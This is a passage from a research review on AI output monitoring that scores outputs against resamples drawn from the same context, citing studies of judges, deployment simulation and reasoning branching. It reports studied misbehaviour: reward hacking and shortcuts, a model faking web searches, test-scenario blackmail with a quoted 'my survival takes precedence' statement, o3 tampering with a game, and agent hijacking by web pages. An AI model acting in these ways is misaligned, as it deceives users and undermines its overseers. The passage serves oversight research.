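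For a monitor, the equivalent case is the phishing request. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried the remedy that Janes and colleagues recommend, which is to combine the average with the difference. They fitted separate weights for the two on half of the data. On the other half, the average quality of the answers this method selected was within 0.02 points of that of the answers selected by raw scores, so the combination avoided the loss but brought no clear gain.

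### An internal signal in different situations

In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) examined whether a signal of *reward hacking* from a model's internal activations keeps its meaning when the model acts as an agent. Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward without doing the task as intended.

They trained versions of a Qwen model on harmless examples, examples of reward hacking, or a mixture. They also trained a classifier to give activations a score from 0 to 1 that distinguishes the harmless version from the hacking version. Each version then acted in a text-based household simulation with added shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished.

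| Share of hacking examples in training | Mean activation score | Steps that took a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| All | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The version with the highest average score took few shortcuts, and the one with the lowest took more than twice as many. A single threshold would therefore work badly across these versions. But the versions are different models, so the table alone doesn't show that the signal's meaning depends on the context.

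A better test of that is whether context helps predict the agent's next action. Wilhelm and Kao defined bad actions broadly, to include invalid moves and steps backwards. The activation score alone predicted them with an AUC of 0.565, and the entropy of the model's next-token distribution reached 0.601. Adding information about the situation, such as the previous action and whether a shortcut was available, to all the internal signals raised the AUC to 0.667.

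For shortcuts, the activation score alone had an AUC of 0.769 and the full set of signals had 0.756, so context didn't clearly help. This result is uncertain because only 184 of 7,322 steps led to a shortcut.

This method learns from labelled outcomes what each feature of the context predicts, so it can learn that an available shortcut makes trouble more likely. A comparison with resamples would miss this if the agent always takes the shortcut.

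### Scoring outputs separately or side by side

A judge can score each output in a separate call, and the monitor then ranks the scores. It can also read several outputs side by side and pick the most suspicious one. Both methods remove a constant that all the outputs share, but side-by-side judging introduces its own errors.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four Llama and Qwen judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering while keeping its factual content. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge was given both answers together, but in only 9% when it scored them separately from 1 to 7.

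The researchers also compared answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well. When the judges scored each answer separately, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared answers side by side, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although they were allowed to. Side-by-side accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers gave a more assertive tone to an answer that broke some instructions, while the accuracy of separate scores stayed about the same.

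Comparing an output with resamples doesn't cancel this kind of effect, because a confident tone is a feature of the output rather than the context. A harmful letter with an unusually reassuring tone might look less suspicious beside nine plainer ones. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments measured how well answers followed instructions and which answers judges preferred, not how suspicious the answers looked.

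In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI judges each compare two good answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, and also score each answer separately 50 times. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Even so, the judges usually picked a winner, and 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question.

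The preferences may have reflected a real difference between the two sets of answers. Both sets averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to appear in the scores. For the same reason, a judge comparing ten letters side by side might notice that only one contains an account number, even if it would give all ten the same score separately.

Separate scores are noisy too. Yagubyan estimates that repeated scores of the same answer have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the noise is normally distributed, the scores of two equally good answers will differ by more than a point about one time in four. This noise makes harmful outputs harder to pick out, though it doesn't raise the monitor's alarm rate. Averaging four scores per output would halve the noise, but the monitor would have to do the same for the resamples to keep the scores exchangeable.

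Side-by-side judging can keep the intended alarm rate if the monitor randomizes the order of the outputs. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally suspicious outputs 70% of the time. If the monitor always puts the actual output first, it will flag 70% of harmless outputs instead of 50%. Randomizing the order brings the rate back to 50%.

The verdict can still depend on which resamples are in the set. Tripathi and colleagues gave three answers to Llama 3 judges and then replaced one. This reversed the preference between the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and the position of the replacement.

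Comparing the actual output with one resample at a time avoids that effect, but the preferences can be circular. In 8% to 11% of cases where a judge preferred A to B and B to C, it did not prefer A to C.

If the monitor flags an output only when the judge finds it more suspicious than all nine resamples, circular comparisons can't raise the alarm rate above one in ten, because the judge can rate at most one of ten outputs more suspicious than all the others. The rate may be far lower. For example, a judge that decided each comparison by coin flip would flag one output in 512.

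A more lenient rule lacks this protection. Suppose the monitor draws 19 resamples and also flags outputs that lose a single comparison. With consistent preferences, it would flag two outputs in 20, or 10%. But if the three most suspicious outputs beat one another in a circle, each loses only once, and the rate can rise to 15%.

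## Whether a resample reproduces what the deployed model would do

All the alarm rates so far are for resamples that come from the same distribution as the actual output. But the actual output comes from a live product with its own system prompt, tools and sampling software, while the resamples may come, weeks later, from a research copy. If the copy behaves a little differently, harmless outputs from the real product can look unusual.

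Suppose a harmless habit appears in 30% of the product's outputs but only 4% of the resamples, and any output with the habit gets a higher suspicion score than any output without it. With nine resamples, the actual output ranks as the most suspicious 30% of the time instead of 10%, so the monitor raises three times as many alarms as intended.

### Replaying real conversations

A company can look for such differences because it has records of what its deployed models did. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called *deployment simulation*, which forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

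1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Generate the next response with the new model.
3. Use another model to grade the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about a tool's results. The share of responses with each kind is the forecast.
4. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

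The researchers applied this to about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 in 100,000 both have an error of 1.5, which was the median error in the paper. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for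 GPT-5.2, the previous model.

Deployment simulation estimates rates and doesn't rank individual outputs. It generates one new response per conversation and sets the original response aside. Suppose misbehavior appears in 35 of 100,000 responses in the product and in the same number in the simulation. The forecast is perfect, even if the simulated model misbehaves in contexts where the deployed one never would. A gap between the rates proves that the resamples come from a different distribution, but the distributions can also differ when the rates are equal.

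### GPT-5.4 on its own conversations

A forecast can fail because people use the new model for different things, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from two sources: its own deployment and that of GPT-5.2. The forecast used only the GPT-5.2 conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

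production rate / forecast = (production rate / simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations).

The first factor is the error from the resampling environment, and the second is the error from the change in conversations. The two errors can partly cancel. The first factor is the closest test of the assumption behind relative scoring, because it compares a model's resamples with what the same model did in the product.

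The resampling environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate in production was 35.2, 21 times as high. The change in conversations can explain a factor of at most 2.5, so even on its own conversations, GPT-5.4 must have shown this behaviour at least 8 times as often in the product as in the simulation because of the environment.

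Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was sampling software that differed from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. The rate of the median kind of misbehaviour also varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Resamples drawn with last month's system prompt have a different context from today's output.

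The system card for GPT-5.5, a safety report released with the model, acknowledged that the estimates probably had "meaningful bias", because OpenAI had found different rates in GPT-5.4's resamples and production data. OpenAI repeated the check in the GPT-5.6 system card, this time comparing GPT-5.5's resamples with its production data. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, where the gaps were mostly consistent with chance, and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception, where several gaps were too large to be chance. Chance alone can produce large gaps when a behaviour is rare. If a behaviour appears about ten times in each sample, the two rates will differ by a factor of more than 2 in one in ten comparisons, even when the underlying distributions are identical.

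Errors of this kind would hardly affect a monitor with a 10% alarm rate. Fabricated facts were the most common of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and GPT-5.4 produced them in only 0.3% of responses. Barber and Ramdas's theorem implies that a mismatch confined to behaviour that rare can add at most 0.3 percentage points to the alarm rate. However, 0.3% is thirty times the 0.01% alarm rate that a monitor needs for a hundred-step task. Mismatches in common harmless features, such as length or tone, could have a much larger effect, but the study didn't measure them.

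To forecast how rates will change, OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so errors that affect both equally cancel. A context shift cancels in the same way when a monitor subtracts the resamples' mean. But if the actual output comes from the product and the resamples come from a simulation, the simulation's errors affect only the resamples and don't cancel. The safest approach is to generate all the samples at the same time on the product's own servers, then send one chosen at random.

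### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Sheahan and Carroll used each of five OpenAI models to regenerate the last response in about 100,000 conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in production.

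The older WildChat conversations gave a rough guide. For three of these models, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Calculator hacking also appeared with WildChat at about the same rate as in production for GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. WildChat was much less reliable for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agentic work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

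An outsider can therefore estimate roughly how often a model misbehaves in ordinary chat. That estimate doesn't help rank an output from a private conversation, because only the company and the user can see its context.

### Tools and outside state

A single response from a coding agent can include hundreds of tool calls. Their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as files that someone has since edited, web pages that have changed, or a service that was briefly down. Recreating these conditions is often impractical, and letting resamples act on live systems can cause the harm the monitor should prevent. For example, nine resamples of the office's letter with a working email tool would send nine more emails.

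Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original run, so that it could give an identical call the original result. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from that time, search a database of earlier tool calls, and read from network services.

They tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw the real continuation of a run and a simulated one, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI also reports that when it resampled GPT-5.4 on its own coding runs, the rates of misaligned behaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

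A judge's failure to tell simulated runs from real ones doesn't prove that they have the same distribution, since a better judge might succeed. In OpenAI's test of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which also served as the judge, simulated runs passed as real 42% of the time. The figure was 42.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers 54,218 coding tasks. The real runs in these tests came at least partly from other models, so the judge may also have noticed differences between models.

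A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. This seems to be a minor problem in ordinary chat, where GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. In the coding simulation, however, the reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. OpenAI gives this comparison little weight because several models produced the original runs.

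The simulator bases its tool results on the original run, so the resamples depend on the output they are supposed to judge. The intended alarm rate then no longer holds for a monitor that ranks outputs, as with rewrites of an output.

An operator can avoid simulating tools by judging one action at a time. The context already contains every earlier tool result, so the monitor can sample several possible next actions and score them before running any. This won't catch harm that only appears over several steps, such as a series of harmless-looking commands that together copy a database.

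### Resampling before or after the reasoning

Many models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer or act. A monitor can draw resamples from before this reasoning, so that each one has its own reasoning and plan, or keep the original reasoning in the context, so that only the final output varies.

Suppose the office's model reasons that a customer might like to compare accounts, and decides to include another customer's number in the letter. If we keep this reasoning and resample only the letter, nearly all the resamples will include the number too, so the letter will look ordinary. Resampling the reasoning as well would show that the letter is unusual, because most of those resamples won't include the number.

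The alarm rate on harmless outputs is the same either way, but the chance of catching a harmful one can be very different. In the earlier model, harmless scores in one context had a variance of 1 and harm added 2 points. Suppose three-quarters of that variance comes from the plan and one quarter from the final wording. If the monitor branches after the reasoning, the plan's share of the variance cancels, and so does any harm in the plan. The table shows the share of harmful outputs caught at a 1% false positive rate when the monitor compares each output's score with the mean score of ten resamples.

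| Source of the harm | Branching before the reasoning | Branching after the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 34% | 1% |
| The final wording | 34% | 93% |

Branching after the reasoning also takes less compute, because the model doesn't have to reason again for every resample. But it is nearly useless against a harmful plan, so a monitor for deliberate misbehaviour should branch before the reasoning. An operator who can generate both reference sets learns more by comparing them. If an output is unusual among resamples branched before the reasoning but ordinary among those branched after it, its high score is probably due to the plan. Deployment simulation regenerates the reasoning along with the response, so its comparison with production tests only resamples branched before the reasoning.

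The monitor should choose the branching point by a fixed rule, such as always branching before the reasoning starts. If it instead finds the most suspicious sentence in the reasoning and branches just before it, most resamples will continue with something less suspicious, because it chose that sentence for being extreme. Harmless outputs would then trigger too many alarms.

### Which steps change the outcome

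The branching point matters most around the few sentences that determine what a model will do. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) located such sentences in the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model. It used one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

For each sentence S in a solution, they generated 100 *rollouts*, or complete continuations, from just before S, and 100 more from just after it. They then discarded the rollouts in which the model had replaced S with a sentence T of similar meaning. The importance of S is

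D_KL[ p(answer | T in place of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ],

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if replacing the sentence makes no difference to the final answers.

The solutions had 144 sentences on average. The rollouts from just after one sentence also serve as the rollouts from just before the next, so each solution needs only one set per sentence, or about 14,400 rollouts in total. If each runs about as long as the original solution, they total roughly 30 million tokens. That much compute is feasible for studying a few cases but far too much for routine monitoring.

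Sentences that set out a plan or revisited an earlier step changed the answer most. Recalled facts and calculations mattered less, because the plan had usually already determined them. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four digits for each 6, which would give 20, and the share of correct rollouts fell between sentences 6 and 12. In sentence 13 it switched to converting the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero.

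A monitor that branched just after sentence 13 would therefore get a very different reference set from one that branched just before it. The branch point hardly matters near the end of a solution. Bogdan and colleagues treated the answer as settled once more than 98% of rollouts agreed on it, and nearly all resamples taken after that point would reach the same answer as the original.

### Sentences that return and hints that persist

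If a rollout omits an idea, the model can restate it later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, corrected for this by resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. They studied four models in a test scenario where the model can blackmail someone over an affair, with 20 blackmail cases per model and 100 rollouts per sentence.

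Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect. The most alarming sentence in the reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to where the model made its decision.

The same paper inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns, and compared resampled sentences with those from other sources, such as handwritten ones. Handwritten sentences mostly had little effect on the final decision, while sentences the model had generated in that context sometimes eliminated blackmail. The immediate effect differed much less. The model changed its plan after 64.7% of the handwritten insertions and 67.4% of the resampled ones. This is another reason to build reference sets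 from fresh resamples instead of edited versions of the output.

Another experiment shows that removing something from the context may not remove its influence. A 14-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and the researchers picked 40 cases where it gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning, and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and the rate usually didn't jump at any one sentence.

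An operator who suspects that a web page has hijacked an agent may want resamples without the page. Deleting the page but keeping the reasoning that followed it would leave some of the page's influence in every resample, so the operator has to start the resamples from a point before the agent read the page.

Customers of a closed model usually can't restart it partway through its reasoning. Gerson and Aditya worked around this by resampling between an agent's complete actions, 20 times from before each action and 20 times from after it. They had OpenAI's o3 play an enlarged game of tic-tac-toe against a very strong opponent. The model could buy hints with points or cheat by tampering with the game.

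In the resampled runs, o3 became more likely to cheat after it tried to read the opponent's source code, even though the attempt failed and gave it no useful information. Resamples taken after that action would therefore contain more cheating, and a cheating run would look more ordinary among them. The evidence is limited because it comes from four runs, and with 20 resamples, a rate near one half has a standard error of 11 percentage points. GPT-5 did not show the same effect.

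## Evidence from anomaly detection and membership inference

Researchers in two other fields have tested a single threshold against comparisons within a context, sometimes using labels to measure which did better. In anomaly detection, they look for unusual ships, payments or patients. In membership inference, they try to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training data.

### Separating context from behaviour

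A heart rate of 150 is normal during exercise but may be an emergency in someone at rest. Contextual anomaly detection splits such data into context x (what the person is doing) and behaviour y (the heart rate). It flags a case if p(y | x), the probability of the behaviour given the context, is low.

A detector that ignores context uses the overall probability of y, which is the average of p(y | x) over all contexts. Because many people exercise, a heart rate of 150 looks fairly ordinary to it, even for a patient in bed. In *Out of Context*, Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026) argue that this averaging hides real anomalies and also flags behaviour that is normal for unusual conditions.

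A detector that models context and behaviour together also has the weakness of flagging samples because their context is rare. *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection* (Bindini, Perini and colleagues, 2025) shows this with simulated data on girls' heights and ages that included few older girls. Standard detectors missed girls who were far too tall or short for their age, and flagged others because few girls in the data were that old.

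A simple contextual score is the Z-score that doctors use for children's growth:

Z = (actual value − value predicted from the context) / standard deviation.

The office's leaking letter has a Z-score of (40 − 10)/3 = 10 relative to its nine resamples, while the harmless security code has a Z-score below 1.

All of this requires knowing the context. Wilkinghoff and colleagues give the example of a camera that detects someone in a museum gallery at night. This is normal if the person is a guard on patrol and alarming if it's a stranger, so the system has to work out who the person is. It can't simply try every context, because it would miss a burglar if it used the best-fitting one and flag a guard if it used the worst-fitting one. An operator who resamples a model doesn't have this problem, because the context is a recorded input that the operator can give the model again.

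### Two sets of suspicious ships

Ships broadcast their position, speed and status, and a vessel fishing illegally may report that it is only travelling. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) tests both kinds of threshold on satellite records of fishing vessels. The researchers cut each vessel's track into stretches of 50 messages and trained an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Worse reconstructions get higher anomaly scores.

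The study defined 25 contexts, each a combination of vessel type and reported status. The threshold for a context was its mean score plus five standard deviations. The thresholds for two groups of vessels that mostly travelled in straight lines were 25% and 36% below the global threshold. The threshold for a group that drifted with the currents was 25% above it.

| | Flagged by the context's threshold | Not flagged by the context's threshold |
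|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the global threshold | 156 | 78 |
| Not flagged by the global threshold | 136 | 107,850 |

The global threshold flagged 234 stretches and the context-specific ones flagged 292, but they agreed on only 42% of the stretches that either flagged. The paper concludes that the global threshold causes both false alarms and missed anomalies, but the data had no labels, so these counts can't show which approach was better.

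The researchers assumed that scores are roughly normally distributed. If so, a threshold of five standard deviations would flag about 0.03 stretches out of 108,220 by chance. Either nearly all of the 292 flagged stretches are real anomalies, or ordinary tracks produce high scores far more often than a normal distribution allows, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

Some indirect evidence favours using context. The researchers also trained a separate autoencoder for each context, and these flagged 160 stretches that the shared autoencoder did not, even when it used context-specific thresholds. Those stretches scored 71% above their thresholds on average, compared with 5% for the 62 that only the shared autoencoder flagged. The extra alarms were therefore mostly not borderline cases, although a ship with engine trouble could also produce a borderline case.

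### Eight datasets with labels

In *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used labelled data, so they could measure whether context helped. They trained two versions of an autoencoder on each of eight tables. One reconstructed every column. The other used one column as the context and reconstructed the rest, and they divided its scores by the highest training score in the same context.

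They picked the context column without using the labels. For each candidate column, they trained a model for one pass through the data, then kept the column whose model best predicted held-out, mostly normal records. If no column helped, they used no context.

| Dataset | AUC without context | AUC with context |
|---|---|---|
| Solar flares | 0.678 | 0.895 |
| Census | 0.676 | 0.743 |
| Contraceptive use | 0.702 | 0.751 |
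| Bank marketing | 0.654 | 0.687 |
| Computer logins | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Server activity | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Spotify songs | 0.697 | 0.665 |
| Network intrusions | 0.674 | 0.639 |
| Average | 0.760 | 0.797 |

Context helped on four datasets, made no difference on two and hurt on two. Nearly three-quarters of the net gain comes from the solar flare dataset, and the average improvement on the other seven is only 0.012. The paper reports a second result for network intrusions, in which the procedure chose no context and the AUC stayed at 0.674.

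The choice of context column mattered a lot. On the network data, using guest logins as the context gave an AUC of 0.639, while using the type of network service gave 0.872. When King and colleagues used the labels to pick the best column for each dataset, the average AUC rose to 0.839. Their reported average improvement of 11.69% for this model also depends on choosing columns with the labels, and an operator looking for unknown anomalies wouldn't have those labels.

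Resampling avoids this choice by holding the whole context fixed. But that includes any harmful part, such as the phishing request.

### Why more data doesn't fix a whole-population test

Suppose an operator ranks each new case against a very large collection of ordinary cases from all contexts. As the collection grows, the p-value approaches the share of all ordinary cases that score at least as high. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, point out that this share can be large for an outlier in a context where scores vary little. The outlier's score is extreme for its context but average for the population, so a larger collection gives a more precise estimate of the share without making the p-value small.

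One of Wu and colleagues' simulations shows this. Each case has a location on a square map and 48 measurements. The variance of ordinary measurements rises from 0.2 at the centre of the map to 2.0 at the corners, with an average of 0.8. An outlier has four times the normal variance for its location, so an outlier at the centre has a variance of 0.8, the same as the average for ordinary cases. As they added reference cases, the whole-population test found hardly any additional outliers, while a test that took location into account came close to finding all of them.

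That test gives each reference case a weight, which is larger the closer its context is to that of the new case. Leaving out some randomisation that makes the guarantee exact, the *localised p-value* is

(w₀ + total weight of the reference cases that score at least as high) / (w₀ + total weight of all reference cases),

where w₀ is the new case's own weight. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rank p-value.

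The gains were smaller on real data. In records of house sales, Wu and colleagues altered the prices of 10% of the test houses by amounts that depended on latitude. With a target false discovery rate of 15%, the localised test found 52% to 87% of the altered prices, depending on the type of change and the prediction model. This was 1 to 6 percentage points more than the whole-population test found.

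The operator also has to decide how close a reference case must be to count. A wide neighbourhood makes the test nearly the same as the whole-population test, while a very narrow one leaves almost no cases to compare with. The shortage of cases gets much worse as the context includes more variables. Suppose the reference cases are spread evenly and the neighbourhood covers a tenth of the range of each variable. It then contains 10% of the cases if there is one variable, but only 0.001%, or ten in a million, if there are five.

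Because an agent's contexts almost never repeat, a past case with nearly the same context will seldom exist. Resamples avoid this problem.

### Contexts with few examples

Without resamples, a detector has to estimate what is normal in a context with few data points. Bindini and colleagues designed a method that also estimates how reliable that estimate is. It uses two statistical models, one to predict the mean of the behaviour from the context and one to predict its standard deviation. Both predictions are more uncertain where data are scarce, so the method gives each case a range of plausible Z-scores instead of a single score.

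They tested it on five small public datasets. The last column of this table shows the best of three detectors that don't distinguish context from behaviour.

| Behaviour to check | AUC of the new method | AUC of a plain Z-score | Best AUC without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rings of abalone | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Strength of concrete | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Current in electric motors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
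| Toxicity of chemicals to fish | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Water resistance of yachts | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The plain Z-score did better than the detectors without context on every dataset, and the new method was clearly better than the Z-score only on the yacht dataset. Using context therefore mattered more than using a sophisticated method. But two older contextual methods each did worse than a detector without context on at least one dataset, so conditioning on context doesn't guarantee an improvement.

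The reliability estimates were useful too. When Bindini and colleagues left out the 5% of cases with the widest ranges, the AUC rose from 0.89 to 0.92 for concrete and from 0.97 to 1.00 for yachts. Leaving out the 5% with the most unusual contexts didn't help, and for concrete the AUC fell to 0.86. A monitor could similarly draw more resamples when the first few leave an output's rank uncertain.

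The design of these tests favours contextual methods. The five datasets contained no known contextual anomalies, so Bindini and colleagues created some by shifting the behaviour by 10% to 50% of its range and leaving the context unchanged. Wu and colleagues likewise altered prices but not locations. Such experiments include no cases where the context itself is the problem, so they provide no evidence about cases like the phishing request.

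Bindini and colleagues also tested the method on 351 patients with a heart-valve defect, where it outperformed the two older contextual methods. However, they counted an aorta as abnormal if it was wider than 40 mm, whatever the patient's age or size, so a fixed threshold of 40 mm would have scored perfectly.

### One threshold for every training example

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular example, such as whether a hospital trained a model on a certain patient's records. Researchers can check an attack's answers because they train the models themselves. The usual evidence is the model's *loss* on the example, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the simplest attack classifies an example as a member of the training set if its loss is below a fixed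 threshold.

A fixed loss threshold is a poor test of whether an example was in the training data, because some examples are easy. A model may have a low loss on a clear photo of a horse whether or not it was trained on that photo. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and used the other half as non-members. The fixed threshold was right about 60% of the time. But of the 1% of photos with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% had been in the training half.

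Their *likelihood ratio attack* compares each photo only with itself:

1. Train 256 reference models on random halves of the data, so that each photo is in the training data of half the models.
2. For each photo, find the probability p that each reference model gives to the correct label. Convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which is roughly normally distributed.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models trained on the photo, and another to the scores from the rest.
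4. Compute the target model's score for the photo. Divide its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second. A high ratio suggests that the photo was in the training data.

An *offline* version needs less compute. It uses only the models that didn't train on the photo, and measures how far the target model's score lies in the upper tail of their scores. The result is a relative score, with the other models' scores on the same photo as the reference set.

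| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| One threshold on the loss | 0.0% |
| A threshold for each photo, from models not trained on it | 1.3% |
| The same, with scores converted as in step 2 | 4.7% |
| Full offline attack | 7.1% |
| Full attack | 8.4% |

In the last two rows, the attack also queries the target with mirrored and shifted copies of each photo. The separate thresholds were essential, because with a single threshold, converting the scores and adding queries raised the detection rate only to 0.1%.

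Most of this gain doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The full attack was right 63.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the single threshold. An older attack with a threshold for each photo was right only 56.3% of the time, but it caught 1.7% of members at the 0.1% false positive rate, where the single threshold caught none. The benefit of resampling could likewise fail to show up in a comparison of AUCs.

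Carlini and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each of the ten classes. This raised the AUC by 2% but didn't help at low false positive rates, because photos within a class still differed too much. Sorting an office's outputs into a few broad kinds of task could fail for the same reason.

A rank among 256 reference models is too coarse for a false positive rate of 0.1%, just as a rank among nine resamples is too coarse for a rate of 1%. Fitting normal distributions avoids this limit. With fewer than 64 reference models, the attack worked better when it estimated a separate mean for each photo but a single variance for all of them. Similarly, a monitor with ten resamples per output could estimate the standard deviation from many contexts, though it would raise more false alarms in contexts where scores vary more than usual.

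The attack performed about as well when the reference models' architecture was similar but not identical to the target model's. When the reference models were trained on photos from another source, the attack caught a smaller share of members at a low false positive rate, even though the AUC went up.

### When calibration raises the wrong scores

*Difficulty calibration* is the simplest form of this correction. If the raw score is the negative of the loss, then

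calibrated score = target model's score − average score of the reference models.

Suppose a photo was not in the training data and the target model has a loss of 2 on it. The raw score is −2, which is strong evidence against membership because models seldom have such a high loss on their training examples. But if the reference models have an average loss of 6 on the photo, its calibrated score is −2 − (−6) = 4. A photo that was in the training data, on which the target model has a loss of almost zero and the reference models have an average loss of 0.5, has a calibrated score of only about 0.5.

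*Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that this happens often. Among CIFAR-10 photos with a loss above 1, calibration sharply raised the scores of about half of the non-members, some of them to more than 7. The paper gives two reasons. First, the reference models learn from only a sample of the possible data, so their average is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Second, the scores depend heavily on the parameters each model happens to learn.

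To fix this, He and colleagues train a small model to predict membership from the raw and calibrated scores together. On CIFAR-10, this caught 5.1% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, about 2.5 times as many as the offline likelihood ratio attack, with one twenty-fifth of the computation. The offline attack therefore caught about 2%, compared with the 7.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different target models, and He and colleagues kept the attacker's data separate from the target's training data.

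The dull letter in the office example shows the same weakness, because it ranked first with a raw score of only 16. A rule that also required a raw score of at least 20, like the first cut-off in screening, would still flag the leaking letter but not the dull one.

Choosing such a rule is harder for a monitor than for a membership attack. He and colleagues could train their combining model on a substitute for the target model, because they knew every member of the substitute's training set. A monitor's operator would need labelled examples of harmful outputs. The operator could get these by deliberately making a model misbehave, but that behaviour might look different from the kind the monitor has to catch.

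### Calibration with the model's own scores

Training dozens of reference models takes too much compute when the target is a large modern model. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, replace the reference models with the target model's own scores on *neighbours*, which are images similar to the one in question. They find neighbours in a test set or generate them by varying the original with an image model. The rest of the calculation follows the offline likelihood ratio attack.

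The neighbours mustn't be too similar to the photo, because if the target model has memorised it, near-copies will also get unusually high scores and the photo will no longer stand out. In an example that Rita and colleagues plot, lightly altered copies scored like members, while heavily altered ones came closer to the scores of models that hadn't trained on the photo.

An auditor can also reduce the problem by using saved earlier versions of the target model. Rita and colleagues scored the neighbours with a version from early in training, before it had memorised much, and the photo itself with the final version, which consistently improved the results. An operator of a language model could similarly draw a reference set from an earlier version, although harmless differences between the versions would then affect the ranks too.

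Across three image datasets and three levels of privacy protection, the method substantially outperformed an earlier single-model attack and closed much of the gap to attacks that use reference models. The results for generated neighbours are probably somewhat optimistic, because Rita and colleagues tried 36 combinations of image-generation settings and reported the best. They also gave the test photos wrong labels before training to make the model memorise them more strongly.

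### Where the analogy breaks down

These methods all compare a score with others from a similar situation, but their reference sets come from very different places.

| Method | Reference set | Match with the case in question | Why the reference set should be clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime monitoring | Other vessels of the same type and status | Approximate | Anomalies are assumed to be rare |
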